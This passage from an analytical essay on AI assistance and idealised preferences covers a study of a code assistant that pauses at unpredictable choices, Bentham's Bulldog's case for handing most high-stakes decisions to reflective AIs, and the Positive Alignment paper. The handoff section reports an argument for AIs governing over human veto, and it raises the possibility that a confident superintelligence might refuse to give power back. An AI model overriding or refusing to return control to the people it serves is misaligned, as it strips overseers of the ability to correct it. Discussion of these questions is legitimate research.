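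They trained three small models on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 other problems, with a larger language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, playing the programmer. On average, the trained assistants raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% compared with a version trained on stretches chosen without regard to predictability. Gemma had also written the training solutions, so the assistants had been trained to predict the same model they were tested with. But they also beat the baseline when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the programmer.

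Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, alone for 25 minutes and then with each assistant for 15 minutes, without knowing which assistant was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
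| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), though it amounts to 14 of 18 people. Participants also rated the trained assistant's suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Multiplying the figures gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person from the trained assistant and about 21 from the other. The trained assistant's main advantage seems to have been that it interrupted people with fewer unwanted suggestions. These results cover what people liked, accepted and deleted, so they don't establish that anyone wrote better programs. All the tests used competition problems, and ordinary software may be harder to predict.

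The participants also had a less cautious assistant than the simulated programmer did. In a pilot, people preferred an η of 4, which sets the cut-off at about 6%. The example above would then include the coin toss, and the assistant could learn to keep writing through three coin tosses in a row. So people liked an assistant that stopped earlier than its rival, but they didn't choose the one that left every real choice to them.

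The experiment is relevant to an AI that pursues idealised preferences because it shows that training can produce an assistant that stops for a person without knowing what the person wants. But the assistant stops because the next step is hard to predict, so it would stop in the same place for a wise programmer as for a foolish one. It pauses only briefly at each decision and starts again as soon as the programmer has typed something. The tests didn't examine whether an assistant would stop for good.

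If this assistant generally stopped when it couldn't predict what people would do, it could end up stopping less and doing more on their behalf as they became wiser. Experts are often easier to predict than beginners because they do the one sensible thing. The assistant would also complete predictable mistakes. If Fred always reached for box A by mistake, it would reach for box A before he did. To leave wise people room to choose, an AI would need to value their making the choice even when it knew what they would choose.

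### The case for putting AIs in charge

Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should aim for AIs to make most high-stakes decisions in their place, which the essay calls a handoff. This is the opposite of the AI fading away in a handover as described so far, where people's decisions replace the AI's. The pseudonymous blogger wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that published it as a personal guest post.

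Before letting AIs make most critical decisions, people should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and should have tested them on lower-stakes work such as running a company. The AIs would also need stable preferences, great intelligence, skill at philosophy, and a willingness to change their values in response to good arguments. Bentham's Bulldog thinks such AIs would be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with a world that superintelligence is changing very quickly.

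The AIs' goal should depend on whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, the AIs should find and follow them. If there aren't, they should act on a compromise among the views that people would reach on reflection. Suppose half of humanity would end up wanting as much total welfare as possible, 30% would give priority to people who exist anyway, and 20% would want to add new people only if their lives were good enough. The AIs would decide as if they were a parliament with seats in those proportions. This is an idealised-preference objective, and it includes no provision for the AIs to step down.

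Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on such a compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that a future in which people keep control would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, the AI would add so much that hardly any plausible value of doing things oneself could outweigh it. But nobody can measure these ratios, and the conclusion is very sensitive to them. If wise people could reach 95% of what the AIs would achieve, a modest wish to govern themselves would be enough to make human control the better choice.

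The essay accepts the seemingly simpler arrangement, in which AIs advise and people decide, only for a transitional period. It compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People also often ignore moral advice. Many who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give most of their money away, go on as before. Bentham's Bulldog expects that most people wouldn't care if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals mattered a great deal.

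This argument is strong for people as they are but weaker for people who have improved, because caring too little about what is right is a guidance gap, like the one Fred has when he hates Steve. People whose character had improved along with their knowledge would act on good advice. In the chess analogy, the beginner would have become a grandmaster, whose veto would weaken Carlsen's play much less. The essay argues that people are unlikely to improve that far before they make choices they can't undo, but not that they never could. So its disagreement with Flint is largely about timing, and someone could accept the whole argument for this century and still want the AI to fade away later.

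If AIs take over early, Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, by which people could take control again. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't see why it would be any safer for humans to hold power that may later pass to AIs than for AIs to hold power that may later pass to humans. One difference is that people can give power to an AI whenever they like, but can take it back from a superintelligence only if it complies, and an AI that was confident of doing better might find reasons not to. The legal process would protect people only if the AI kept to it even when it disagreed with the result.

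The essay proposes that people who don't want AIs making their decisions could have unfettered control of the solar system and a large share of resources, while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people care little about distant galaxies, so they might give up almost nothing they value. The AI would stop making decisions for them but keep acting elsewhere. People who mind living beside a far stronger power would still object, because an AI that controlled the surrounding galaxies could return at any time.

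The essay also challenges the idea that "people" means only humans. It predicts that nearly all future beings with feelings will be digital, and one way to hand over power would be to give them political rights. They could be so numerous that they would eventually make almost every decision by ordinary voting. Handing power to everyone whose decisions should count would therefore mostly mean handing it to AIs if digital minds deserve votes, but would leave humans in control if they don't. Improvement might make humans more willing to grant those votes, so wiser humans could end up with less power than unwise ones.

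Bentham's Bulldog also praises the statement of values that Anthropic published for its Claude models. In the quoted passage, Anthropic hopes Claude will be good by the standard of a true universal ethics, if one exists. If not, the standard is any privileged consensus that would emerge from extrapolating humanity's moral traditions in ways people would endorse. Failing that, the standard is the document's own ideals, as people committed to them would refine them. The second standard is close to CEV. Like CEV's definition, it sets out what is good without implying that Claude's work ends when people meet it.

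### Growth without an endpoint

Parliaments of idealised people and moral truths both suggest that reflection reaches an end point, but *Positive Alignment* doesn't assume this. The paper, whose writers include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI safety has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology once concentrated on illness. It calls for AI that also supports people's health, relationships, character and sense of purpose. It describes a landscape with several valleys into which a system's behaviour can settle. Some valleys are failures, such as flattery or manipulation. Others are ways of flourishing, and which is best depends on the person and the setting.

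Even if flourishing has no endpoint, an AI could still fade away, as long as the test is whether people can keep improving by themselves. A parent similarly steps back when a child can go on learning without help. An AI that waited for people to finish improving would never fade away. Suppose people's wisdom grows by three points a year with the AI and one point a year without it. The AI would then still have something to add after a thousand years. If people learn to grow by three points a year on their own, its guidance adds nothing, although they are still nowhere near an endpoint and may still need its power for other things.

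The paper uses a different test for whether guidance is acceptable. It distinguishes "consented guidance", where a person authorises the AI to help bring their everyday actions into line with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else defines or enforces those goals. A person could choose an AI that just follows instructions, or one that pushes them to develop over the long run. The government of reflective AIs that Bentham's Bulldog recommends would count as imposition wherever it pursued goals that people had neither chosen nor agreed to let it choose.

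Consent also lets people end the guidance regardless of how wise they are. Someone who still makes terrible decisions can withdraw permission, and someone who has become wise can renew it because they enjoy the AI's company. But consent, like voting, works less well when people disagree. Each person can dismiss their own tutor, while an AI that prevents epidemics protects everyone or no one. If Ana and Ben want that protection and Cleo, who is equally wise, wants the AI gone, *Positive Alignment* would leave the question to many overlapping centres of oversight instead of one. Those bodies could let Cleo live without an AI tutor, but they would still have to decide whether the AI that watches for epidemics stays on.
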